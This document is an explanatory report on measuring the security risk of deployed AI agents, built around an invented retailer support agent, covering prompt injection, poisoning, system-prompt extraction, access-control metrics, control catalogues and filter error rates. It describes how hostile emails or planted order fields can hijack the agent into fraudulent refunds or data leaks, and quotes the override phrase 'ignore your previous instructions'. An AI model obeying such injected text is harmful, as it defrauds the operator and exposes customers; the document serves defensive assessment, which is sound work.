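# Measuring the Security Risk of Deployed AI Systems

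## What a security risk profile measures

A security risk profile describes how much harm attackers could do through an organisation's deployed AI system, and includes the supporting measurements and their uncertainty. Systems built on large language models need their own measurements because a stranger can change what they do by writing to them in plain English. Operators and auditors want to know how often attacks will succeed, how much harm each successful attack will do, and how soon someone will stop it.

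A security risk profile measures the risk of a whole *deployed AI system*, which is a model in real use together with its prompts, data sources, tools, permissions and the people who oversee it. The prompts include the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places ahead of everything else the model reads. Tools let the model act. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. A system that works in this loop is an *agent*.

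### The running example

This example and its figures are invented. A retailer uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads customers' emails and order records, searches a store of documents such as the returns policy, and can issue refunds of up to $200. It receives 600,000 messages a year from outside, and the retailer assumes that 60 of them, or one in 10,000, are hostile. An attacker who hijacks the agent can make it issue 30 fraudulent refunds an hour, so a hijack costs up to $6,000 an hour.

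The retailer cannot simply block attackers, because the agent has to read mail from strangers. Hostile messages arrive by the same route as complaints about late parcels.

### The attacks and their names

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues voluntary guidance on measurement and security. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorted the known attacks for NIST by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker must control. A draft successor appeared on 9 November 2026 as Special Publication 2400-102. In it Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, keep the title and the general arrangement. The new edition concentrates on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them, according to NIST (2026), which is taking comments until 18 December.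 Until a final version replaces it, the 2025 edition supplies the settled definitions. (It is not the only catalogue; OWASP, a software-security foundation, has a 2026 list of risks.)

Between the two editions, "AI systems" became "SI systems". SI stands for "super intelligence", and only the name has changed. An executive order of 29 September 2026, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the older term across federal agencies. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. *AI by any other name* (Dickey) points out that the legal definitions are unchanged for now, and that the difficulty is for governance programmes, which have to reconcile the two vocabularies. NIST is still updating its own pages, and its documents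 from earlier in 2026 use "AI", so an auditor searching them should try both terms. In a NIST document, "SI system" means an AI system, not a machine that outthinks people, which is roughly what developers mean by superintelligence.

Most of the attacks work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it.

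In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker is the system's own user and writes instructions meant to override the system prompt. Jailbreaks, which are closely related, aim to get around restrictions on what a model will produce. *Indirect prompt injection* requires no access to the system. The attacker only needs to plant instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, and the person harmed is often the user. Attackers can put the instructions in a part of the page that people don't see, encode them, or use a short first instruction to send the model to another page that contains more. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that makes an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker, and another that makes the assistant send copies of it to everyone in the contact list, so that the injection spreads like a worm.

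Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on who counts as the user, as the example of the retailer's agent shows. A customer who types into a chat window is plainly a user. A customer's email is better treated as content that the agent reads for the retailer, so an instruction hidden in it is an indirect injection. Testers should record which convention they use, because the success rate of one kind of attack is weak evidence of the success rate of the other.

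*Data poisoning* works more slowly. The attacker plants data in a training set, a document store or an agent's memory, and the system's behaviour changes later. Developers train large models on text from a vast number of websites, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the web domains on a training set's list and replace their content. The retailer's document store is a more immediate concern. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack called Phantom in which a single crafted document was enough to serve several hostile purposes. They classify this as indirect prompt injection because the model reads the document while in use. For measurement, it belongs with poisoning because the document stays in the store and can affect every later query that retrieves it, whereas a hostile email has its effect when the agent reads it.

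Once an attacker controls the agent, the harm comes from the *misuse of permissions* that the agent legitimately holds. For example, a fraudulent refund requires no bug in the payment software, which processes it as it would an honest customer's refund. If the agent had other tools, the same hijack could run arbitrary code or leak data from the agent's environment.

The last group is *theft of data or of the model*. Attackers can extract passages of training data, the system prompt, or records the model has been given, sometimes just by asking for them. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. They also report that models revealed email addresses at rates above 8% in some cases, though the models could attach an address to the wrong person. Stealing the model itself is harder.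 Researchers have shown that exact copying through queries is impossible, but an attacker may build a model that performs about as well, or learn enough about the original to attack it more effectively. A retailer that rents its model from a vendor has more reason to worry about theft of its order records than theft of the model.

How often an attack occurs depends partly on what the attacker must control. Poisoning a training set requires control over some of the training data, and tampering with a model requires access to its parameters. An injection into the retailer's agent requires only an email account.

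### Risk, before controls and after

No known defence stops all of these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output, and to build the rest of the system accordingly. If some attacks will get through, an organisation has to ask how many and at what price.

NIST's general guidance on the subject is its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, now under revision. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines risk as a combination of two things: the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. For attacks on a system in continuous use, a count per year is more convenient than a probability, which gives

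risk = successful attacks per year × average loss from each.

If attackers hijacked the retailer's agent five times a year, and each hijack lasted two hours and cost $12,000, the risk would be 5 × $12,000, or $60,000 a year. The full expected-loss calculation must also account for uncertainty in each input. A single $60,000 loss per year would give the same figure, but a small firm that could survive five losses of $12,000 might not survive it. A profile should therefore report the frequency and the loss per incident alongside their product.

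Controls can change either factor. For example, a filter that stops hostile emails lowers the frequency, and a cap on refunds lowers the loss. *Risk before controls*, which auditors often call inherent risk, is the risk the system would have with no controls in place. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the existing controls working as well as they actually do, so the difference between the two is how much the controls reduce the risk.

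The residual figure describes the agent as it is deployed. The figure before controls is always an estimate, because hardly anyone runs an agent with its safeguards off, and it depends on what counts as a safeguard. If an auditor considers the $200 limit part of the agent's design, it applies to both figures. An auditor who considers it a control leaves it out of the first figure, and the loss from a single fraudulent refund then has no obvious ceiling. Two auditors who disagree about the limit could therefore report very different benefits from the same controls, even if they agree on the residual risk.

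The residual figure is also the one to compare with the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear. NIST leaves that amount to the organisation because it depends on the use and the setting. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what an organisation should achieve, includes demonstrating that a system's residual risk stays within the tolerance.

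### Three families of measures

A profile draws its evidence from the safeguards around the model, the model's behavior under attack, and the people and software that detect trouble.

*Control-environment measures* describe the safeguards. One is the share of the agent's permissions that its work requires, so an agent scores worse if it can change customers' addresses but never needs to. Another is an input filter's recall, the share of attacks it catches.

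*Model-behaviour measures* describe what the system does when someone attacks it or when its data or version changes. The best known is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, for a stated attacker, system and number of tries. Another is drift, which a tester can track by giving the agent the same set of messages every month and counting how many of its decisions have changed.

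*Detection-capability measures* describe how often and how fast the organisation notices and stops attacks. Time to detect runs from the start of an attack to its discovery. Time to contain runs from discovery to the point where the attack can do no more harm.

The framework's outcomes relate to all three families of measures, though it does not group them this way. NIST asks organisations to regularly assess whether their existing controls are effective, to evaluate the system's security and resilience, and to include response times for failures among their safety metrics.

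A security risk profile needs more than one family of measurements. Assessors who pick only one usually pick controls, because an auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a filter is installed, but an installed filter can still fail. Many filters are themselves language models, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors are open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. The common practice of multiplying the two failure rates can therefore understate the risk. Suppose that the filter misses 10% of hostile messages and that the agent, tested without the filter, obeys 10% of them. If the two failures are independent, 1% of attacks succeed, or 0.6 of the retailer's 60 a year. If the filter misses exactly the messages that the agent obeys, 10% succeed, or six a year. Assessors have to attack the filter and the agent together to find out which case applies, because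 separate tests would show the same 10% failure rates in both.

A different problem with a low attack success rate is that it doesn't measure the consequences of a successful attack. Suppose testers find that 1% of attacks succeed against the retailer's agent, and 1% against another agent that can only read the returns policy. The retailer's agent poses a much greater risk, even though the rates are equal. Even a low rate can give attackers a good chance of success if they can keep trying. At 1%, the chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The true rate may also be higher than 1%. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations can understate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would achieve, and that a result holds only for the moment of the test, since new attacks appear and models change.

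Fast detection limits losses that build up over time but does little for losses that happen all at once. If the retailer stops a hijack after ten minutes, the attacker has received five refunds, worth at most $1,000 in total. But if the hijacked agent starts by sending a customer's name, address and purchases to an outside account, stopping it after ten minutes helps that customer no more than stopping it after ten hours, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

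There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on a single set of results. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI (NIST, 2026). NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their systems. Under that model, a risk profile needs a date and a plan for the next round of measurement.

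### Scores, rates and money

The measures produce different kinds of number, and many bad profiles come from treating them alike.

An *ordinal score* gives only rank order. An auditor might rate the retailer's logging from 0 (none) to 3 (complete and reviewed daily). A 3 is better than a 2, but the scores don't show how much better, and the step from 0 to 1 may matter far more than the step from 2 to 3. Averages of such scores therefore have no clear meaning.

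A *rate* is one count divided by another. Rates support arithmetic comparisons. For example, a filter with 90% recall misses twice as many attacks as one with 95%. A rate is incomplete without its denominator, so a tester who reports a 2% attack success rate also needs to state who attacked, how many times and against which version of the system. Times to detect and contain, measured in minutes or hours, support the same comparisons.

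Expressing risk in *money* lets an organisation compare security with its other concerns. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a notice about draft guidance on technology risk, recommends stating risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with non-technical risks when they allocate resources. A finance director who cannot judge whether an attack success rate of 2% is tolerable can judge a loss of $60,000 a year. However, every such estimate rests on assumptions about frequency and loss, which a single dollar figure hides. An attack success rate can be converted into money given the number of attempts and the cost of a successful attack. An ordinal score such as "2" cannot be converted without fresh data, because it doesn't specify how many attacks succeed or what they cost.

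### Risks without a number

Some risks will have no number. Under the framework's Measure 1.1 outcome, organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks first and properly document the risks they will not, or cannot, measure. NIST's companion playbook, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-1.1* reproduces, adds that the record should justify leaving a risk unmeasured.

The rule is meant to keep readers from mistaking a blank in the table for a zero. NIST states that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily high or low. It also lists reasons for the blanks. A vendor may not disclose how it tested its model, or may have used metrics that do not fit the customer's purpose. Laboratory results may differ from those in real use. There is no consensus on reliable metrics, and people can game the existing ones.

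The clearest example of a risk the retailer cannot measure is poisoning of the data the vendor used to train the model, because the retailer cannot inspect that data. A useful profile entry would name the risk, explain why it has no number, record what the vendor has disclosed, and name the manager who accepted the gap.

The figure of 60 hostile messages is an assumption. The retailer could not easily confirm it from its own records, because a count of detected attacks omits those that nobody noticed. The yearly loss is proportional to this figure, so if the true number were 600 and nothing else changed, the loss would be ten times as large. The profile should label the figure as an assumption wherever a calculation uses it.

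## Measuring access controls and what the system can reach

The retailer can find out exactly what a hijacked agent could do, because the agent's permissions are settings in the retailer's own software, whereas it can only guess how many hostile messages it receives. An assessor starts by listing the organisation's AI systems and defining what each one includes. The assessor then records what data each system reads, which tools it can use, whose identity it acts under and who can write to the material it reads. Most measures of access are counts taken from that record.

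### Listing the systems

An inventory of AI systems is harder to compile than a list of servers because departments buy AI products without telling the security team, and vendors add AI features to software the organisation already owns. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), warns that embedded AI can be difficult to identify, especially in purchased products. For AI used in cyber defence, it says the inventory should cover models, agents, data, keys and programming interfaces, along with their integrations and permissions. The same items are worth recording for a customer-service agent.

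The assessor should not rely on the register that system owners fill in, because purchase records, expense claims, login records and network logs all reveal systems that nobody declared. Megas and colleagues recommend sorting network traffic into four groups, one of which is traffic from the organisation's own AI tools.

The first measure is the share of systems inventoried, which is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many systems exist. Suppose the retailer's register lists eight AI systems, and a separate search of purchase records and network traffic finds six, of which four are in the register. The retailer now knows of ten systems, but reporting that it had inventoried 80% could overstate its coverage, because the ten leave out any system that both the register and the search missed. A better estimate uses only the six systems from the search. The register held four of them,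 or 67%, which suggests that the retailer has about 8 ÷ 0.67 = 12 systems and that two are still missing. (Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next.) The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and probably too favourable, since a system that its owner never declared is less likely to have left a purchase record.

The assessor next sets the boundary, and a workable rule is to include anything that could change what the system does and anything the system could change. For the support agent, that means the model, the system prompt, the document store, the order database, the refund tool and the staff who can suspend the agent. The vendor's training data also meets the rule, and the assessor records it as a dependency but does not measure it.

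### Describing a deployment in six parts

A compact form for the record comes from Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, who describe a deployment as

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H).

M is the model, or several models working together. C is the process that assembles the prompt and the rest of the model's input. D is the set of data sources the system can read, and T is its tools and connections to other software. A is the authority people have delegated to the system. H is human oversight, including incident response.

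Tools and authority have separate entries because the same tool can be given different levels of authority. For example, the same refund software could have a limit of $20 or $200.

The table describes two of the retailer's deployments that use the same model.

| Part | Customer-support agent | Returns-policy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor's current model | The same model |
| Context | System prompt, customer's email, retrieved records | System prompt, visitor's question, retrieved pages |
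| Data | Email, all order records, document store | Published returns policy |
| Tools | Document search, order lookup, email, refunds | Document search |
| Authority | Refunds of up to $200 without approval | None beyond answering |
| Oversight | Support manager can suspend it | Web team can take it offline |

A hijacked assistant can give a visitor a wrong answer about returns, while a hijacked support agent can pay out refunds and disclose customers' addresses. An assessor who tests only the model examines one of the six parts and misses this difference, because both deployments use the same model.

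Natanzi and Tang argue that tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size. They give medium priority to a public chatbot without tools and high priority to an agent with access to email, a calendar and a browser. They consider the risks most urgent when a system combines untrusted content, private data and the ability to act, as the support agent does. These rankings are the two researchers' judgement, based on a literature review rather than incident counts. They also write risk as a function of exposure, attacker feasibility, impact, defence maturity and observability. Because they don't specify the function or any weights, an assessor can use it as a checklist but can't calculate anything with it.

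### Filling in the record

For *data*, the assessor records the most sensitive material the system can reach, even if the system rarely reads it. Megas and colleagues treat a model as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access in use. The support agent mentions one order in a typical reply, but it can look up every order, so it needs the same protection as the whole order database.

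Natanzi and Tang recommend declaring each tool's scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and level of risk. The assessor should fill in these entries from the tool's credentials, because the short description that developers write for the model may not match what those credentials allow. A tool described as "look up an order" may hold a database login that can also edit or delete orders.

An agent can act under three kinds of *identity*. It can have its own account, act with the rights of the user it is serving, or borrow an account from an employee or other software. Borrowing is the worst arrangement because the logs don't show whether the agent or someone else using the account took an action. Having its own account makes the agent traceable, but administrators tend to give that account enough rights to serve every user, which is more than any one user should have. Acting with the user's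 rights limits what the agent can reach. In the best arrangement, the agent logs in with its own account, the software limits each request to what the current user may see, and the log records both names.

The assessor then lists who can write to each thing the agent reads. Anyone in the world can write to the retailer's support inbox. Customers can write to the order records, which look like internal data, because they fill in the delivery-instructions field. A stranger can therefore plant text there by making a small purchase. Suppliers upload product manuals to the document store. The system prompt is the only input that the retailer's developers fully control.

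Together, the entries for identity and writers expose what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority for them. Natanzi and Tang consider it the most dangerous pattern in agents. In the retailer's case, a stranger who sends a hostile email can use the company's authority to issue refunds. To prevent this, or at least reconstruct it later, the system has to track who authorised each action and which untrusted content influenced it.

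### Five measures of access

The record supplies the numerators and denominators for five measures. The retailer's results below cover 90 days where a period applies.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Retailer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems inventoried | Systems found by a separate search that were already in the register | All systems found by that search | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Permissions unused | Granted permissions that the agent did not use in the period | All permissions granted to the agent | 7 of 12 (58%) |
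| Agents with their own identity | Agents whose account no person or other software shares | All known agents | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| High-impact actions needing approval | Types of high-impact action that software blocks until a person approves | All types of high-impact action open to the agent | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Retrieval requests checked | Requests for restricted data that software checked against the user's own rights | All requests for restricted data | 96,000 of 120,000 (80%) |

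A low figure is good for unused permissions. For the other measures, a high one is.

*Unused permissions.* The support agent holds 12 permissions. In 90 days it used five: it read email, replied to customers, looked up orders, searched the document store and issued refunds. It never changed a delivery address, issued store credit, exported order records, edited the document store, or read stock levels, staff calendars or supplier price lists. The unused share is (12 − 5) ÷ 12, or 58%.

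The retailer gets no benefit from these permissions in an ordinary quarter, but a hijacker could use all of them. The retailer should first remove the permission to edit the document store, because even a brief hijack could leave a poisoned document behind.

Some of the unused permissions may still be necessary. If the agent issues store credit only during the January returns season, a count from April to June will show that permission as unused. The assessor should ask the system's owner about each unused permission before recommending its removal. A permission that was used may also be unnecessary, since it may appear in the logs only because an attacker used it or the agent used it by mistake.

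The percentage also depends on how the software divides permissions. If the retailer had granted the seven unused permissions as a single "order manager" role, the agent would hold six permissions and leave one unused. The percentage would fall to 17%, but a hijacker could still do just as much. Assessors should count individual actions, and they should compare two systems only if they counted both the same way.

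Removing every unused permission would still leave much of the danger in place. If the retailer removed all seven, the unused share would fall to zero, but a hijacker could still take $6,000 an hour because issuing refunds is part of the agent's job. The unused share shows how much access an organisation can remove without losing anything. To measure how harmful the remaining access is, the organisation also has to estimate the loss that each permission makes possible.

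*Agents with their own identity.* Megas and colleagues want AI systems to have unique, traceable identities, and give this their highest priority. Three of the retailer's five agents have their own accounts. The other two share one, so if either deletes a file, investigators cannot tell which agent did it. They also cannot measure either agent's unused permissions, because the logs combine the activity of both.

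*High-impact actions needing approval.* Someone first has to decide which actions are high-impact. Natanzi and Tang include actions that are hard to undo, such as sending confidential information, deleting files and making payments. The retailer counts refunds, store credit, address changes, exports of order records and edits to the document store. Software blocks the exports and edits until a manager approves them, so 2 of the 5 high-impact actions, or 40%, need approval.

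A count of actions taken gives a different answer. The agent issued 7,400 refunds in the 90 days and took no other high-impact action. No person approved any of these refunds, because the retailer requires approval only for actions that the agent never takes. The profile should report both figures.

The retailer left ordinary email replies off its list, although a reply can disclose an address and the disclosure can't be undone. Adding them would lower the share to 2 of 6. Because the list depends heavily on judgement, the assessor should publish it with the percentage.

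Approval also has to mean that a person can stop the action before it happens. US bank examiners now have a framework from the OCC (2026), the regulator of national banks, that covers risk tiers for agents and both "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" controls. These terms usually mean that a person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. Only human-in-the-loop approval belongs in the numerator. The approver also needs to know what the action is. Natanzi and Tang recommend asking whether the user sees a faithful preview of it, since a manager who sees only "Agent requests export: approve?" has little basis for refusing.

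*Retrieval requests checked.* This measure matters most where one agent serves many people with different rights. When a customer asks about an order, the software should confirm that the order belongs to that customer before the agent receives the record. The retailer's software runs this check on lookups by order number but not on searches by name, so it checked 96,000 of the 120,000 requests.

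The denominator leaves out requests for public documents. If the retailer added 80,000 searches of its published policies and counted them all as checked, its result would rise from 80% to 88% even though customers' data would be no safer.

It also matters when the software checks access rights. Many AI systems find documents through *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software converts a question into an embedding and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to it. Megas and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary database query, which lets a developer tightly control which records come back. A search by meaning is harder to restrict. Natanzi and Tang therefore recommend enforcing access rights before the search wherever possible, so that documents the user isn't allowed to see don't affect the results. If the software searches everything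 and filters afterwards, restricted documents can push permitted ones out of the results, and a single fault in the filter gives the model restricted text.

A check against the user's rights is only as reliable as the system's identification of the user. The retailer identifies customers by email address, which a sender can forge. Unless the mail system verifies senders, an attacker who knows a customer's address can pass the check on every request.

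### Existence, coverage and effectiveness

A control can exist without covering every path to the harm, and even one that covers every path can fail. Assessors often report evidence that a control exists as though it also established that the control has full coverage and works. The retailer's $200 limit on refunds illustrates the differences.

To establish that the limit *exists*, the assessor needs the current settings of the software that enforces it, in this case the payment service. A written policy is not enough. Neither is a line in the system prompt telling the agent never to refund more than $200, because it only instructs the model, and an attacker who hijacks the model can override it. Assessors usually discover a false "yes" by asking which piece of software would refuse a $201 refund and finding that nobody can name one.

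Measuring *coverage* requires a list of every route to the same result. Comparing the results with the control's log is one way to check the list. Suppose the payment ledger contains 7,400 refunds from the agent's account, but the log for the $200 limit contains 7,030 decisions. The limit covered 95% of refunds. The other 370 might have gone through an older interface that doesn't check the amount, which the retailer keeps for orders placed before it changed payment providers.

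This comparison works only if the agent has its own identity, because otherwise nobody can tell which refunds in the ledger are the agent's. It also finds only routes that someone has used, so it would miss the agent's unused permission to issue store credit. Store credit is worth nearly as much to a thief as a refund, and the refund limit doesn't apply to it. The assessor would find that route in the list of permissions.

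The 95% coverage figure describes ordinary refunds, which take whichever route suits the order. An attacker who discovers the older interface will use it every time, so the limit offers no protection against that attacker. The $6,000-an-hour estimate would then be far too low, because it assumes that no refund exceeds $200.

Measuring *effectiveness* requires a test. The assessor uses the agent's credentials to send a $201 refund request straight to the payment service and checks whether the service rejects it. The assessor should also try two $150 refunds on the same order and a refund in another currency, and should test each route separately.

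The common error is to test the model instead of the access control. For example, a tester emails the agent to ask for a $500 refund, the agent declines, and the tester records that the limit works. But the payment service never received a request, so its log contains no refusal. The tester has seen how the model behaved on one occasion and still doesn't know what would happen if an attacker got past it.

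Limits enforced by ordinary software are relatively easy to test, because the same request under the same settings should get the same answer. Natanzi and Tang prefer such controls wherever they can express a security requirement outside the model, partly because auditors can inspect them. Human approval is less predictable, so the assessor has to measure how often it catches improper requests. For example, a tester could add 20 improper export requests to a manager's normal queue. If the manager rejects 14, the approval step caught 70%. With only 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A manager who rejects none of them is approving requests without reading them, even though the approval screen covers every export.

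The profile should list the three findings separately, even if the organisation later combines them into a score from 0 to 3. The retailer can see from "exists, covers 95% of refunds, refused every test on the main route" that it should close the older interface, but it could not see this from a single rating of "mostly effective".

### Catalogues of controls

Several organisations publish lists of controls that an assessor can start from. Some lists apply to an individual system and others to an organisation's whole security programme. Most are better at establishing which controls should exist than at testing whether those controls work.

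SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls. An *overlay* adapts it to a particular technology by selecting controls, modifying them where necessary and adding guidance. NIST is still writing its overlays for AI and does not require anyone to use them. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (renamed on 20 October 2026), describes five planned uses but lists no draft later than an annotated outline from January. In that outline, NIST (2026) intended to publish drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June) and complete the series in 2027. The overlay for agents is last in the planned order.

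The January outline covers predictive AI, such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so it fits the retailer's agent poorly. Its guidance on least privilege (granting only the access a task requires) is still useful, and extends the principle from human users to services, models and data pipelines. NIST leaves the organisation to decide the minimum access, and the outline sets no acceptable level for unused permissions. NIST also assumes the organisation already has the controls that SP 800-53 prescribes for systems of moderate impact. An assessor who used only an overlay at a company without those controls would overlook basic weaknesses.

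The Cyber AI Profile, the NIST draft by Megas and colleagues, covers more ground in less detail. It gives each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework a priority from 1 to 3, separately for securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The priorities indicate what to do first and don't measure how well an organisation is doing. Megas and colleagues describe setting them as a subjective exercise. For securing AI systems, traceable identities and least privilege both have priority 1, an inventory of software has priority 2, and authenticating users and services has priority 3. The draft classes this last outcome as "foundational", which it distinguishes from low priority. An assessor who worked only on the priority 1 outcomes could give every agent its own identity without making sure that other software can't impersonate it.

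The profile, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, is not final either. NIST held working sessions in April and May 2026 and is reviewing comments on the December 2025 draft. Participants at an earlier workshop discussed the need for consistent terms, more specific guidance and a profile that stays stable over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). Because the priorities may change, an auditor who relies on them should give the date of the draft.

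The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has published a finished catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, along with materials for assessment and audit, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) had 243. Vendors and operators can use an accompanying questionnaire to state which controls they have implemented. The retailer can use the answers to quickly learn what a vendor claims about controls that the retailer can't inspect. Because the respondent has the most to gain from answering "yes", the assessor should ask for the settings and test results behind the important answers.

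The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) also assesses an organisation's AI security programme, rather than a particular system. It has 12 categories, including identity management and data security, with five levels in each. Each level from the second upwards has one to three indicators, and an organisation that meets one is probably at or near that level. A companion document lists the evidence that an assessor should examine for each indicator, such as logs, configurations and registry entries.

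The Cloud Security Alliance says the model doesn't show whether a particular AI project is secure. The retailer could reach level 4 in identity management across the company while the support agent still had its seven unused permissions. Organisations may also replace the indicators with their own equivalents, so two companies at level 3 may have met different requirements. The model is most useful for deciding where a security team should invest. Its publisher advises most organisations against aiming for level 5 in most categories.

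*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, starts with threats from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI and matches them to controls in SP 800-53. It does this separately for a system's environment, software platform, model and data. The guidance for one control can differ between these elements, which encourages the assessor to ask where a control applies as well as whether it exists. The paper also discusses residual risk and provides interview questions with sample answers.

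Those questions are a practical way to begin an assessment, especially for auditors who know conventional software better than AI, but an interview can only show what people believe about their controls. The four elements also have no separate entry for delegated authority or human oversight, so an assessor who follows them should add both from the six-part description. Otherwise the assessor could overlook the agent's power to issue refunds without approval among the details of the software platform.

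The quickest option is Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, a set of 13 questions that produces a list of relevant risks and suggested controls. Google offers it for information only, as a way to start conversations. The questions cover inventories, access controls, testing and whether the organisation deploys agents that take actions. The access question concerns who can read or copy models, datasets and related code, so the retailer could truthfully answer "yes" even if its agent had permission to export every order record. The tool requires no evidence, so its result depends on how well the person answering knows the systems.

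For the support agent, the controls matrix is the best of these starting points, because it is complete, current and meant for individual deployments. SAFE-AI's interview questions would help the assessor identify who is responsible for each control. Neither would show that the agent used only five of its 12 permissions or that 370 refunds bypassed the limit, so the assessor also needs access to the retailer's logs and permission settings, and should arrange it before the assessment begins.

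## Measuring input and output filters

The payment service applies the $200 limit the same way to every request, whatever the attacker writes. A filter has to judge text, so it lets some attacks through and blocks some messages from honest customers. An assessor needs to measure both error rates and then work out how many errors of each kind to expect at the volume of mail the retailer receives.

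### Where filters sit

A filter can check text at four points. An *input filter* reads what the user sends. A *retrieval filter* reads what the agent fetches, such as documents and order records, before the model sees it. A *tool-call filter* checks an action the model has requested before other software carries it out. An *output filter* checks the reply before it reaches the customer.

A filter's position determines which attacks it can stop. If an attacker hides an instruction in the delivery-instructions field of an order, an input filter on the retailer's email never receives it. A tool-call filter could still stop the resulting refund. An output filter could remove another customer's address from a reply, but it could not recover a refund that the agent had already paid.

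Google's *Controls*, a list of safeguards matched to risks, recommends checking inputs for prompt injection and outputs for injection, harmful actions and data disclosure. It counts anything the model passes to other software as output. A model's developer and its customer can both add these checks, so the retailer doesn't have to rely on its vendor's filters.

### How filters decide

*Pattern rules* look for fixed words or formats, such as "ignore your previous instructions" or a 16-digit card number. They run quickly and are easy to inspect, but attackers can evade them by rewording. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a set of such rules on prompt injections and found that it caught only 3.5% of them. The rules raised no false alarms on the ordinary prompts in that test, but they flagged 23% of a separate set of harmless prompts, most of which discussed security.

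*Trained classifiers* are small models that have learned from labelled examples. They give each text a score, usually from 0 to 1, and the filter flags anything at or above a chosen threshold.

*Model-based judges* are general language models that answer a question about the text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gave a judge the user's request and the result of one tool call, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. A judge can take context into account, but it costs more to run, and the attacker's text can mislead it. In *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a judge missed 71% of attacks, and 81% when each attack included a sentence telling the judge that the content was verified as safe.

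### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Three rates describe a filter's performance:

- *Recall* is the number of attacks flagged divided by all attacks.
- The *false positive rate* is the number of harmless items flagged divided by all harmless items.
- *Precision* is the number of attacks flagged divided by everything flagged.

Suppose the retailer's input filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Over a year, it would produce these results:

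| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 5,999 | 6,056 |
| Passed | 3 | 593,941 | 593,944 |
| Total | 60 | 599,940 | 600,000 |

The filter catches 57 of the 60 attacks, but its precision is 57 ÷ 6,056, or 0.9%. More than 99% of its alarms are false because harmless messages outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more alarms than the attacks do. Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*. If *b* is the share of messages that are hostile, then

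precision = (*b* × recall) ÷ (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate).

If a vendor tested the same filter on a set in which half the messages were attacks, its precision would be 99%. Test sets with such a high share of attacks are common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that looks for signs of hijacking in agents' activity records. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. An assessor should therefore calculate precision from the recall, the false positive rate and the organisation's own base rate instead of using the vendor's figure.

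The retailer's base rate is an assumption. Precision would be 8.7% with 600 hostile messages a year and 0.1% with six. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

For half the retailer's alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless message in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a tester would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000 harmless messages, which is how many messages the retailer receives in 18 days. This is because seeing no false alarms in *n* harmless messages gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

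### Blocking, review and the threshold

If the filter blocks everything it flags, about 16 honest customers a day will get no answer. Human review avoids this, but at three minutes per alarm, 6,056 alarms take about 300 hours a year. If reviewers cost $40 an hour, each alarm costs $2 to review, and each hostile message found costs about $212.

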